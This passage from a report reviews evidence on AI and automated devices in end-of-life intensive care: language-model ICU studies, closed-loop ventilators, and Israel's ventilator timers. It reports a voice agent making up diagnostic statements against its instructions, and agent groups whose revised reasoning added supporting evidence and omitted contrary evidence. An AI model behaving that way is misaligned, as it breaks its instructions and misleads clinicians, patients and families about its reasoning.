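Most of the programs described so far do a single job, such as scoring organ failure or predicting how many doctors would withdraw treatment. A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can attempt nearly all of these jobs. It could summarise Anna Weiss's record, estimate her chance of dying, write an explanation for her daughter Clara and fill in the withdrawal form. One program would then cover the first four levels of software involvement, leaving only the doctor's signature outside it. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on how well such models assess very sick patients.

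### Following a patient through a long stay

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the records of 94 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. At 930 points in these stays, a model had to classify the patient as improving, stable or deteriorating, list the urgent problems, and suggest up to five actions for the next hour, using only the information recorded up to that point. Senior intensive care doctors, who could read the record of the whole stay, supplied the correct answers and listed actions that would have been dangerous.

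| Model | Patient's status correct | Suggestions on the danger list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30–46% | 14–30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23–31% | 17–47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15–32% | 8–12% |

The ranges cover four ways of giving the model the record, from the latest half hour alone to a structured memory of trends and earlier events. Picking one of the three statuses at random would be right 33% of the time, so GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 did worse than guessing in all four set-ups.

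Part of the difficulty lies in the test. When Gemini had the record of the whole stay, its answers matched the doctors' almost perfectly, so it didn't lack medical knowledge. Doctors at the bedside can't see the future either, and Shen and colleagues didn't measure how doctors would score with the same partial record. The nearest comparison is with the treatment patients received, where reviewers rated 5% of 2,196 recorded actions as potentially harmful. They used a slightly different standard, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 5% and 47%.

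With the structured memory, GPT-5.4 made at least one good suggestion in 68% of cases, up from 48% with a simpler search of the record, but the share of dangerous suggestions also rose, from 23% to 47%. Of the 394 dangerous suggestions, 135 concerned blood pressure and vasopressors and 53 concerned ventilation or sedation. The model tended to identify part of a syndrome and propose the full standard treatment before ruling out reasons against it. These errors mostly involve overtreatment, and the test didn't cover decisions about whether to continue life support.

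GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were recent models when the study came out in May 2026. Their makers have since released stronger ones, so the scores probably understate how well the models a hospital could use now would perform.

### Changing a judgement on day five

Shen and colleagues also found that models kept their early interpretation of a patient after later evidence contradicted it. This would undermine Weiss's time-limited trial, which depends on a fresh judgement on day five.

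Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later went onto a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within the next day, once with only the current evidence and once with its own previous estimate as well. With the main model, Qwen3-8B, the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. In seven other open models, all fairly small, using the previous estimate also hurt accuracy more often than it helped. The main model showed the same pattern when it predicted the need for vasopressors.

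The researchers then kept the patient's current measurements fixed and changed only the earlier estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. If forecasts of death behaved the same way, two programs that put Weiss's risk at 40% and 80% on day one could still differ by about 12 points on day five, even if they received identical results that day.

The main model's estimate also changed more in response to worse measurements than to better ones. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, after the researchers altered the patient's breathing measurements.

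| Size of the change | Patient gets worse | Patient gets better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 | −12 |
| Moderate | +31 | −19 |
| Strong | +45 | −26 |

Some of this gap arises because an estimate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. Correcting for that reversed the gap slightly for subtle changes but did not remove it for larger ones. A patient who got much worse and then recovered just as much could therefore end with a higher estimate than at the start. In a time-limited trial, that could count against a patient who had responded to treatment.

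These results cover hours, not days, and come from small models that were barely better than chance at the task, with a discrimination of 55%. Zeng and Zhang did not test any leading commercial models. *RealICU* suggests that larger models have a related problem, but does not show that it is equally severe.

Telling the model that its earlier estimate might be outdated slightly increased its errors. A stricter rule kept a revised estimate only if the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction, and otherwise used a fresh estimate made without the earlier one. This rule removed nearly all the extra error, but it kept the revised estimate in only 6% of cases, and on average those estimates were no better than fresh ones.

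So on day five the program should probably assess Weiss without access to its earlier verdict, though it could still use her earlier test results. *RealICU* offers mixed support for this. Deleting the hypotheses the system had written about each patient, while keeping its record of measurements and events, improved Qwen3's suggestions but made Gemini's less useful.

### When models review their own forecasts

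A preprint from September 2026 tested groups of language model agents that checked each other's work and revised their estimates of whether intensive care patients would die. The figures here come from the summary in Yesil (2026), *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk*, which does not name the models. The study used two sets of 1,607 patient records. The agents revised their estimates in 84% of cases in one set and 56% in the other, without clearly improving their ability to tell who would die. The average risk score rose in both sets. Of the 761 revisions that crossed the threshold for predicting death, 757 changed the prediction from survival to death.

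A general rise could be a correction if the first estimates were too low. The two accuracy measures that Yesil names assess how well the scores rank patients, so they can't settle this. The agents' reasoning is more worrying. Compared with a simple vote, the revised answers included more evidence for the prediction but included evidence against it less often, by 22 percentage points in one set and 7 in the other. A doctor could easily mistake the longer list of reasons for a more careful assessment.

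In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model rated patients as low risk less often than intensive care specialists did. It missed fewer patients who developed delayed cerebral ischemia, a shortage of blood to the brain after a bleed, but raised more false alarms. As with mortality alerts, whether this pessimism is a fault depends on what the alarm leads to.

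A written explanation may not help a doctor spot the error. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) found that a language model's explanations of death forecasts usually pointed in the right direction but often gave few of the patient's values. It warns that such explanations can sound too certain when test results are missing. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) takes a more promising approach, plotting how the death score changes as the agents retrieve each piece of evidence. Weiss's doctor could see, for instance, that one kidney result had produced most of the rise, and check that result.

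### Advice about dying patients

Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, tested GPT-4o in July 2024. They wrote 100 provocative questions, such as whether Black patients need less opioid because they tolerate pain better, and 84 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the patient's age, ethnicity or diagnosis. In one pair, they asked whether to give opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, aged 30 in one version and 90 in the other. Three palliative care doctors looked for bias in the answers.

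Raters found bias in 33% of ratings for the direct questions and 26% for the pairs. The most common fault in the direct answers was leaving a prejudiced premise unchallenged. In the pairs, the most common fault was advice that might lead a doctor to withhold care from one of the two patients. But the raters often disagreed. At least one saw bias in 57% of the pairs, while a majority did in only 15%. The model is also more than two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The questions are public, so a hospital could run them on the model it plans to use.

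There is even less evidence on decisions about resuscitation or withdrawal. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* includes an exam question about a patient with no advance directive. GPT-4o's answers varied among three options, and it took seven attempts for one option to reach a majority. In one attempt it recommended counselling the family against aggressive treatment because of the poor prognosis, and in another it rejected the same answer as possibly dismissive or judgemental. Clara would hear very different advice depending on which attempt her doctor read, though a single exam question can't show how often answers vary like this.

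Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would give a model the records of patients on life support and ask whether to continue treatment, try another week of it or withdraw it. Existing studies suggest how to design one. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, gave six models four hospital dilemmas, posing each one in five separate sessions, which exposes answers that change between sessions. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) examines, in five areas including end-of-life care, whether models change their recommendations when patients state their values. In one version, the model must first rate its default on a scale from prolonging life to quality of life. If those ratings proved consistent, they would show a doctor which priority the advice favoured before the model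 considered the patient's wishes.

The hindsight method in *RealICU* would be much less useful for decisions about withdrawing life support, because the record of a patient who died after withdrawal doesn't show whether she would have recovered if life support had continued.

### A voice agent in the emergency department

Mortality alerts prompt a doctor to discuss a patient's goals, whereas ED GOAL-AI holds that conversation itself. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues tried it with 55 patients in a North American emergency department (*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, 2026). The patients' average age was 74, and 35 of them qualified by age alone, without any of the listed serious illnesses.

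Each patient talked with an AI agent on a tablet for about five minutes. The agent asked what a good day looked like, how they understood their medical problems, what mattered most to them in future care, whether they had discussed this with people close to them, and what would be most important if time became short. It ran on the researchers' own equipment, using a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, that they had fine-tuned on 500 invented conversations based on real transcripts. Its instructions were to make no statements about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment and to refer medical questions to clinicians.

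Forty-nine patients finished the conversation, 46 found the system acceptable, and 52 rated it completely respectful. Patients felt almost as well heard by the agent (4.25 out of 5) as by their doctors (4.49). The researchers surveyed only patients, so the staff's opinion is unknown, although the treating clinician had to agree before anyone approached a patient. A researcher stayed in the room, and a physician trained in these conversations was available to take over if a patient became distressed or the system failed badly. Rahman and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

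In one conversation the agent made up diagnostic statements despite its instructions, and in two others it repeated questions. The researchers traced these faults to how the software stored the conversation, and saw no more after fixing it. But all the faults had occurred in the first 23 conversations, and only 32 followed. Having 32 conversations without a fault is compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 9%. When some seriously ill patients cried, the agent replied with phrases such as "I completely understand", which doctors learn to avoid because they imply an experience the speaker hasn't had.

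None of the five questions asks the patient to choose or refuse a treatment, which limits how far the agent can steer anyone. An agent that discussed resuscitation would have far more influence. The material given to the agent in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* includes a sample user whose goals are to avoid suffering and being a burden. In one scenario, the user learns that their cancer has spread and faces the question of what should happen if their heart stops. Reminding the user at that moment that they didn't want to be a burden may be faithful to what they said, but it could also push them towards refusing resuscitation.

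The study didn't track what happened to the answers. If Weiss had spoken to such an agent on arrival, her words could have helped Clara on day five, as long as the hospital had kept the conversation itself and not just a model's summary.

### From a draft to an order

In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) studied written explanations for patients and families. GPT-5 and Japanese intensive care doctors answered 15 questions about three invented patients near the end of life, and other doctors revised GPT-5's drafts. Thirty doctors and nurses rated the revised answers 4.3 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.2 for both the doctors' answers and GPT-5's unrevised drafts. Ratings for medical quality differed less, at 4.0 for the revised answers, 3.7 for the doctors' and 3.5 for GPT-5's. Fifteen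 people from outside health care also rated the revised answers the most empathetic. The benefit may have come from revision itself, since the researchers did not test doctors revising a colleague's draft or their own.

The doctors in this study had instructions to revise the draft. A doctor with a full unit can accept it as is, and the study gives no evidence that an unrevised draft is better than what the doctor would have written.

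*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, a review for intensive care doctors, sorts uses into three tiers. It puts drafting documents in the lowest tier, where mistakes are reversible and easy to notice, but still requires a clinician to review the draft. It puts prognosis, triage and ventilator changes in the highest, which it restricts to supervised research or pilot projects. A draft withdrawal order should go in the highest tier, even though it is a document, because staff often can't undo a withdrawal.

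An agent with access to the record system could go further and enter the order. Shen and colleagues mention an earlier test, MedAgentBench, that puts models in a simulated record system and scores whether they complete assigned tasks. An agent that filled in Weiss's withdrawal form without a typing error could score well even if she had improved overnight. *RealICU* tests a model's judgement but doesn't let it act. Neither test shows how often an agent would turn a wrong judgement into a correctly completed order, or how often the doctor signing it would notice the error. Until someone measures both, a hospital could let an agent draft routine notes but deny it permission to prepare or enter withdrawal orders.

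## Ventilators that adjust themselves

Language models can only write or enter orders, but some ventilators already change a patient's life support many times an hour without anyone's approval. They are therefore at level five of the five levels of software involvement. However, these changes are meant to keep the patient alive, and the ventilator's rules leave almost no room for changes that would let the patient die.

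Engineers call this closed-loop control. A sensor measures something about the patient, an algorithm compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator, such as a valve or a pump, changes the treatment. The sensor then measures the patient's response, and the cycle repeats. A thermostat does the same with a thermometer and a boiler. With an ordinary ventilator, a nurse closes the loop by reading the monitor and turning a dial.

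### What INTELLiVENT-ASV controls

INTELLiVENT-ASV is a mode on ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. According to the company's brochure, *INTELLiVENT-ASV*, the mode uses three sensors. The first measures airflow close to the patient, which shows how the lungs are working and whether the patient is trying to breathe. The second measures oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The third measures carbon dioxide in the air the patient breathes out.

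Staff enter the patient's sex and height and can select a condition such as brain injury or chronically high carbon dioxide. They then check the target ranges for oxygen saturation and carbon dioxide. After that, three controllers can run automatically, following the rules in Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024).

| Setting | What the controller responds to | Automatic range | Usual pace of change |
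|---|---|---|---|
| Minute volume (air moved per minute) | Carbon dioxide, or the patient's own breathing rate | 70–200% of normal for the patient's size | Up to 1% per breath |
| Oxygen in the air supplied | Oxygen saturation | 21–100% | Up by a tenth of its value every 30 seconds, or down by a twentieth every minute |
| PEEP (pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths) | Oxygen saturation | 5–24 cmH2O | 1 cmH2O every 6 minutes |

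While the patient makes no effort to breathe, the first controller responds to carbon dioxide levels. After the patient has triggered five breaths in a row, it normally responds to the breathing rate instead. It raises support when breathing is fast, which suggests that the patient is tiring, and lowers support when breathing is slow. If oxygen saturation drops into an emergency zone, the oxygen supply jumps to 100% and an alarm sounds.

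Staff can narrow some of these ranges. The upper limit on PEEP is 15 cmH2O unless they change it, and a separate limit on airway pressure defaults to 30 or 35, depending on the condition they selected. For oxygen, they can set a minimum between 21% and 30%, but no maximum below 100%. They can also turn on an alert for when the oxygen passes a chosen level, but it doesn't stop the rise.

Staff can also switch any controller to manual. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II* (Bernardi, Bettex and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which staff should switch oxygen and PEEP to manual if a blood test shows a saturation more than 5% below the sensor's reading. Staff spend less time adjusting settings, but they have to choose sensible targets and notice when a sensor is wrong.

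### Weaning and withdrawal

Weaning means reducing a ventilator's support as the patient recovers. INTELLiVENT-ASV's weaning function, Quick Wean, is off until staff turn it on. Quick Wean lets carbon dioxide rise slightly, which encourages the patient to breathe, and gradually lowers the minute volume to 70% as long as the patient's breathing rate stays acceptable.

Staff can also allow the ventilator to start spontaneous breathing trials, which test whether the patient can breathe with very little help. The patient must first meet a list of conditions for 30 minutes, including needing no more than 40% oxygen. By default, automatic trials start only between 8 am and 8 pm. During a trial, the minute volume target drops to 25% and PEEP to 5 cmH2O, and the ventilator adds only a little pressure to each breath. The trial normally lasts 30 minutes. It ends early if, for example, an adult breathes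 more than 35 times a minute for over three minutes, or stops triggering breaths. The ventilator then restores the earlier settings.

The ventilator also returns to its former level of support after a successful breathing trial. The screen shows that the trial succeeded, but the machine can't end its own support even when the patient has recovered, so somebody has to decide whether to take the tube out. Hamilton Medical states that responsibility for this decision "rests solely with the physician/operator", who must also consider things the ventilator doesn't measure, such as whether the patient can cough well enough to keep the airway clear.

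In terminal weaning, clinicians gradually withdraw a ventilator from a dying patient by lowering the support in steps, much as they do in ordinary weaning, but the right response to almost every reading is different.

| | Recovering patient | Dying patient |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of lowering support | To see whether the patient can breathe alone | To stop a treatment that the team and family have decided against |
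| Oxygen saturation falls | Restore support | Expect it, and watch for distress |
| Breathing becomes fast and laboured | End the trial | Give more comfort medicine, and perhaps lower the support more slowly |
| Breathing stops | The ventilator takes over | The patient is dying, as everyone expected |

A saturation of 82% produces the same signal in both cases. The cases differ in what the doctor and the family have decided, and the controller has no input for that.

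### The ACTiVE trial

The best evidence on how well the loop does its intended job comes from the ACTiVE trial, published as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of starting ventilation. The analysis covered 1,201 patients, of whom 602 had INTELLiVENT-ASV and 599 had conventional ventilation under a strict protocol. Researchers excluded another 313 randomised patients because they couldn't obtain written consent after enrolment.

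The main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with death counting as zero. The median was 16.7 days with the closed loop and 16.3 without it, which isn't a significant difference. Mortality at 28 days was also similar, at 37.2% and 36.5%.

Ventilation quality, a measure of how well pressures and gas levels stayed within safe ranges, was better with the closed loop. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the trial for intensive care doctors, notes that only 13% of patients had enough data for this comparison. Fewer patients in the closed-loop group had severely low oxygen (16.0% versus 21.1%), but that difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. The comparison group also received unusually careful manual care, so the closed loop might help more in hospitals with fewer trained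 staff, though the trial can't show that.

In both groups, clinicians decided when to remove the tube. More than a third of the patients died, and some of those deaths presumably followed a decision to withdraw treatment. The trial's main outcome scores such a death as zero days, like any other, so the result partly depends on human decisions rather than the ventilator's performance. ACTiVE is good evidence that the loop keeps patients within targets about as safely as careful staff do, but it wasn't designed to examine what happens when staff no longer want those targets met.

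### Limits in the American guidance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers on designing and testing such devices. The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can take another approach that satisfies the law.

It recommends entrance criteria, which cover the information a device needs about the patient before automatic control begins. For instance, INTELLiVENT-ASV won't start controlling minute volume without a good enough carbon dioxide signal. Exit criteria cover the information the device gives staff when automatic control ends, so that they can take over safely.

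The guidance also recommends considering limits on what a device can deliver. One example is an anaesthesia machine that never supplies less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in air. Hamilton's controller has the same minimum. This limit prevents a machine from suffocating a patient with a gas mixture too low in oxygen, but a patient with failing lungs can still die while receiving 21%.

When a closed-loop device detects a fault, it enters a fallback mode. According to the FDA, this mode should not impede the user's ability to take over safely, and designers should allow for the time and training a person needs to respond. In one of its examples, a drug pump that loses its sensor alerts staff and keeps delivering the drug at a preset rate. INTELLiVENT-ASV's fallback also continues treatment. If a signal is unreliable for 30 seconds, the affected controller freezes and an alarm sounds while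 the device keeps ventilating the patient.

The guidance also recommends that devices log mode changes, automatic adjustments and clinicians' interventions, so that investigators can trace the cause of a failure. Hamilton's ventilator stores at least ten days of breath-by-breath data. Such a log could show that someone turned off automatic oxygen control at three o'clock and that the delivered oxygen then fell to 21%. But an investigator would need the patient's notes to tell whether this was an agreed withdrawal, a reaction to a faulty sensor or a mistake.

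Manufacturers should also state whether the device makes decisions about therapeutic objectives, for example by choosing its own target. This may be the most important disclosure for life support, because a device that can choose its target could, in principle, choose a lower one for a patient it rates as hopeless. With INTELLiVENT-ASV, staff control the target ranges, although fixed rules shift them a little. For example, the oxygen saturation range depends partly on the current PEEP, and Quick Wean raises the carbon dioxide range. The guidance calls for disclosure but doesn't forbid devices from setting objectives, so it would do little to prevent a ventilator from setting its own.

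The guidance does not mention end-of-life care or the withdrawal of life support. It often refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop medical equipment, for matters such as fallback modes, alarms and logging. The omission would be easy to fix, because the guidance already calls for manufacturers to identify the intended patients and when the device should not be used. A manufacturer could add that staff must turn off automatic control before withdrawing treatment.

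### Withdrawing support with the loop running

Suppose Anna Weiss is on a ventilator in this mode when her daughter Clara agrees to stop treatment. The nurse gives morphine and the respiratory therapist turns the oxygen down to 21%, but the controllers are still on automatic, or somebody switches them back on. We have to infer what would happen next from Hamilton's control rules, because the manual's chapters on ventilation, weaning and risk don't cover withdrawing ventilation from a dying patient.

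Once Weiss's saturation fell below the target range, the controller would raise the oxygen by a tenth of its current value every 30 seconds. At that pace, the oxygen would go from 21% to 100% in eight and a half minutes. If her saturation reached the emergency zone, the controller would raise the oxygen to 100% at once. Judging by the times to death in the Canadian units described earlier, the oxygen could reach its maximum before a typical patient died.

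Morphine also slows breathing. If Weiss stopped triggering breaths, the ventilator would take over and go back to following her carbon dioxide. As that rose above the target range, the controller would increase the minute volume, up to 200% of normal. This would counteract both the therapist's change and a side effect of the morphine.

The rules alone aren't enough to predict how much longer she would live. Her team has also stopped the vasopressor, and extra oxygen wouldn't restore her blood pressure. But Clara might see the oxygen figures rise and wonder whether her mother was improving. She would also hear alarms that staff can silence for only two minutes at a time. Later, as Weiss's circulation failed, the sensors would probably lose their signals and the controllers would freeze. The ventilator would then keep supplying at least 100% of the normal minute volume until somebody stopped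 it.

Changing the targets wouldn't solve this. Staff can lower the saturation range by at most five percentage points, or by two if they have selected the setting for chronically high carbon dioxide, as they might for a patient with Weiss's lung disease. Starting a breathing trial wouldn't work either, because the ventilator would end the trial and restore support when her saturation fell too far or she stopped breathing on her own.

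The therapist therefore needs to switch the controllers to manual before the first reduction. If the team removes the tube instead, the ventilator can no longer act on the patient. An experienced therapist would probably know to make the switch, but a withdrawal protocol written for ordinary ventilators may not include it. Hamilton's risk analysis covers users who think the controllers are on automatic when they aren't. During a withdrawal, the more worrying mistake is thinking they are on manual when they are still on automatic.

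The same mistake is even easier to make when a team withholds treatment. The doctor and Clara might agree to continue the ventilator but not to increase its support. An automatic oxygen controller could still raise the oxygen from 50% to 100% overnight. Staff can cap PEEP in automatic mode, but they can cap oxygen only by setting it by hand.

Both mistakes prolong treatment, and staff can correct them in seconds, so they are far less dangerous than a machine wrongly lowering support. But the patient still receives treatment that she or her family had refused, which could be unlawful in England.

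A manufacturer could add a withdrawal setting that turned off all the controllers and quietened the alarms but left every reduction in support to staff. This would prevent the control loop from counteracting those reductions without letting the machine enact any itself. The main danger is that somebody might select the setting for a patient who is supposed to recover, so it should require a second person's confirmation and stay clearly visible on the screen. Ventilators designed to stop at a set time, as proposed in Israel, would go much further, because the machine itself would end support.

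### Deterioration that staff don't see

Closed loops can also cause a problem before anyone has discussed withdrawal. The FDA warns that a device can hide a patient's decline by changing the treatment to keep a measurement steady. Without the device, the measurement would have set off an alarm, or someone would have had to increase the treatment by hand.

Imagine that on day three Weiss has a saturation of 93% on 40% oxygen. Overnight her lungs get worse and the controller raises the oxygen to 70%. In the morning her saturation is still 93%. A doctor who checks only that number will think she is stable, and may tell Clara so.

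Intensive care doctors often divide the pressure of oxygen in the blood by the fraction of oxygen the patient is breathing. If the pressure stayed at 76 mmHg, this ratio would have fallen markedly, from 190 to 109. If her lungs were healing instead, the controller would lower the oxygen while her saturation stayed the same, and the team might miss a good reason to extend her time-limited trial. Before the day-five meeting, the doctor should check how much support the ventilator has been giving as well as the results. Hamilton's ventilator can plot that support over the previous 72 hours.

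The oxygen alert would help if staff had turned it on. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024) compared INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop system, with conventional ventilation in 53 patients, who spent three hours on each. The quality of oxygenation was about the same. With INTELLiVENT-ASV, staff adjusted the ventilator by hand less often, but oxygen-related alarms were more frequent and lasted longer. The extra alarms could make up for some of the lost contact with the patient, or staff could learn to ignore them. The study followed stable patients for a few hours, so it can't show which is more likely when a patient is slowly getting worse.

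The FDA is also concerned about automation bias and about staff losing skills they no longer practise. It suggests that training should let people experience failures of the automation, including missing alarms. That seems sensible for withdrawal too, because a therapist who had once seen the controller turn the oxygen back up in a simulation would be unlikely to forget to switch it off.

### Blood pressure, sedation and comfort medicines

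Other closed-loop devices besides ventilators could be running when a team stops treatment. Examples from the FDA include systems that adjust fluids or vasopressors according to blood pressure, and anaesthesia machines that adjust a drug according to the brain's electrical activity. The FDA warns that these two loops can affect each other, because anaesthetic drugs tend to lower blood pressure. If a nurse gave a dying patient more sedation while a blood pressure loop was running, the loop would presumably give more vasopressor. As with the ventilator, this is an inference from how the loop works, not a reported case. The team would have to stop the automatic control as well as lower the vasopressor dose.

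None of the FDA's examples is a device that gives comfort medicines to dying patients. The closest practice described so far is the Saskatchewan order set, which ties doses to nurses' symptom scores. Software could easily calculate the dose, but a closed loop would also need a sensor for distress. A brain activity monitor estimates how deeply a patient is sedated, not whether she is comfortable. A loop that aimed for deep sedation could give her far more of the drug than she needed.

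Breathing rate is easier to measure, and fast breathing can signal distress. But opioids slow breathing even in patients who are comfortable. A pump that gave Weiss morphine until she was breathing slowly enough would record an overdose as a success. A maximum dose would limit the danger, but some patients would reach it while still short of breath, and a nurse would have to be there to notice.

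## Israel's proposal for ventilators on timers

An Israeli government committee specified a ventilator that would stop its support at a set time unless somebody had extended the session. It wouldn't resume support if the patient stopped breathing, whereas Hamilton's ventilator restores support when a patient fails a breathing trial. The committee wanted to let dying patients come off a ventilator without anybody switching it off.

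### The law behind the timer

Israel's parliament passed *The Dying Patient Law, 2005*, usually called the Dying Patient Act, in December of that year. It covers people with an incurable condition whom a senior doctor expects to die within six months even with treatment. If a competent patient doesn't want her life prolonged, doctors must withhold treatment. If a patient can't decide for herself, they may withhold ventilation, dialysis or resuscitation when she is suffering significantly and there is accepted evidence that she wouldn't want them. But section 21 doesn't permit anyone to stop a continuous treatment if stopping could kill the patient, even if she asks.

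Doctors may, however, decline to renew a treatment that comes in cycles, such as dialysis. They may also leave a ventilator off if it stopped by accident, such as in a power cut, as Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2017) explain in *Making Decisions About Artificial Ventilation at the End of Life*. The Act also counts a naturally continuous treatment as cyclical if someone planned it that way in advance "using appropriate technological means", a phrase the drafters wrote with a timer in mind.

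If Anna Weiss were in an Israeli hospital and her doctors expected her to die within six months, they might be able to cancel her next dialysis session on day five, but they would have to leave the ventilator running. Her daughter Clara's memory of a passing remark might not justify even cancelling the dialysis, because the Act presumes that patients want to live and favours life when there is reasonable doubt.

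The ban on stopping comes largely from Halakha, Jewish religious law. In *Timers on ventilators*, Ravitsky (2005), a bioethicist who sat on the public committee that drafted the law, explains that Halakhic writers compare a dying person to a flickering candle. Letting it burn out is acceptable, but putting a finger on it is wrong, even if death at that moment would be the right outcome. Because the objection is to how death comes about, a different procedure can remove it. The committee's chairman, the rabbi and doctor Avraham Steinberg, argues similarly in a lecture, *The Respirator*. He calls life extremely important but not an absolute value, so people are not always obliged to prolong it, though they may not hasten death.

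Rabbis disagree about whether switching off a ventilator is forbidden. Chaim David Halevi, a former Sephardi chief rabbi of Tel Aviv, thought doctors should switch off a ventilator that was merely delaying death, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pulling the plug*.

The idea of putting ventilators on timers predates the Act. Observant Jews already used timers to control lights on the Sabbath, when they may not touch the switch. Barilan (2015), in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, traces the medical use to 1978, when the head of a religious hospital proposed it to the hospital's rabbi, Eliezer Waldenberg. Waldenberg's reply is in Steinberg's slides. Emergency patients would go straight onto machines that ran for 12 or 24 hours, and doctors would use that time to find out whether there was any hope, much as in a time-limited trial. Waldenberg approved, but wanted repeated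 tests of whether the patient could breathe unaided. If a patient with no hope failed them, doctors would be forbidden to restart the machine. He was discussing people with injuries such as a crushed brain, a much narrower group than the Act covers.

### Sessions, warnings and the cut-off

Early descriptions had short ventilation sessions. Ravitsky gave a week as an example, and The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes euthanasia bill* (2005) described a 24-hour cycle with a red light or alarm after 12 hours. Mordechai Halperin, the health ministry's head of medical ethics, chaired the committee that worked out the details, and he sets them out in a 2008 Hebrew article whose title means *The Control System ("Timer") for Turning Ventilation into Cyclical Medical Treatment*.

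The first session would last between one and three months, so patients could get used to the ventilator before deciding whether to stay on it. Staff could extend the session by the same period again, by six months, or by one week. There would be four warnings.

| When | Purpose |
|---|---|
| One or two weeks before the cut-off | An orderly discussion about whether to continue |
| 24 hours before | An urgent discussion, if the first one hasn't happened |
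| 2 hours before | A last chance to prevent the cut-off |
| At the cut-off | An alarm that staff can stop once they have checked that somebody approved letting the session end |

Patients, relatives and staff would take part in the discussion, and the patient or her representative could ask for more time at any point. A psychiatrist would have to approve any decision that meant the patient's death. Whoever set the timer would have to confirm the choice twice on the screen. Staff would have to record each decision in advance, except for an emergency extension, which they could record afterwards.

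If nobody extended the session, the ventilator would drop to a pressure of 5 to 8 cmH2O, just enough to offset the resistance of the breathing tube so that the tube itself wouldn't hasten death. The backup breaths that normally start when a patient stops breathing would be off, though a patient who could breathe alone would live. This closely resembles the breathing trial described in the last section, except that full support would not resume if the patient failed.

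Halperin's committee wanted to start with people who have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a motor neuron disease, and who would accept a ventilator only if they could later come off it. He argues that the timer would prolong their lives, because without it they might well refuse ventilation. But people with ALS can live for years on a ventilator, so many wouldn't count as dying under the Act's six-month limit. The legal scholar Orit Kamir complains in *To Die with Dignity* (2024), a Hebrew law review article, that this limit leaves the Act applying to almost nobody.

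### What became of the timers

Engineers at Sheba Medical Center, near Tel Aviv, developed the device. About eight years after the Act passed, Siegel-Itzkovich reported in *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested* that the health ministry had set aside 50,000 shekels for each of ten timers. Charles Sprung, who ran an intensive care unit at Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem, planned to try them on mannequins and then on patients, at first without letting them stop anyone's ventilation. He said that the timers had had repeated technical problems and that he couldn't predict when they would be ready.

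Hadassah registered a 20-patient trial, *Safety of the Automatic Respiration Transfer System- Timer*. It was due to run from January 2013 to January 2014, but the registration has not been updated since November 2012. In early 2015 Barilan wrote that the hospital's ethics board had just approved a pilot study. Nobody appears to have published results, and there is no sign that a timer has ever ended a patient's ventilation.

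Barilan's account suggests why the engineering was hard. Manufacturers build ventilators so that they almost can't stop by accident, because the first users, polio patients and people under anaesthesia, would die if the machine failed but could otherwise expect years of life. A timer makes the patient's survival depend on somebody remembering to act.

Without timers, Israeli doctors mostly limit ventilation by not starting it. Gilbar and Karako-Eyal interviewed 22 doctors at four hospitals. The doctors generally didn't connect dying patients to a ventilator when they thought it unjustified, and they knew they weren't allowed to disconnect patients already on one. The law was harder to follow in emergencies and when relatives were involved. Hadassah Magazine describes a patient who had explicitly refused a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the neck for a breathing tube. His family consulted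 another rabbi, who said they must prolong life no matter what, and the doctors did the operation. The patient died in intensive care a few weeks later.

Courts have found another way around the ban for some patients with ALS. In 2014 a man asked to come off his ventilator, and the attorney general proposed that doctors could lawfully lower its oxygen in stages to 21%, the level in ordinary air, but not switch it off. The court agreed without examining the difference between the two. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023) argues that it conflicts with the Act.

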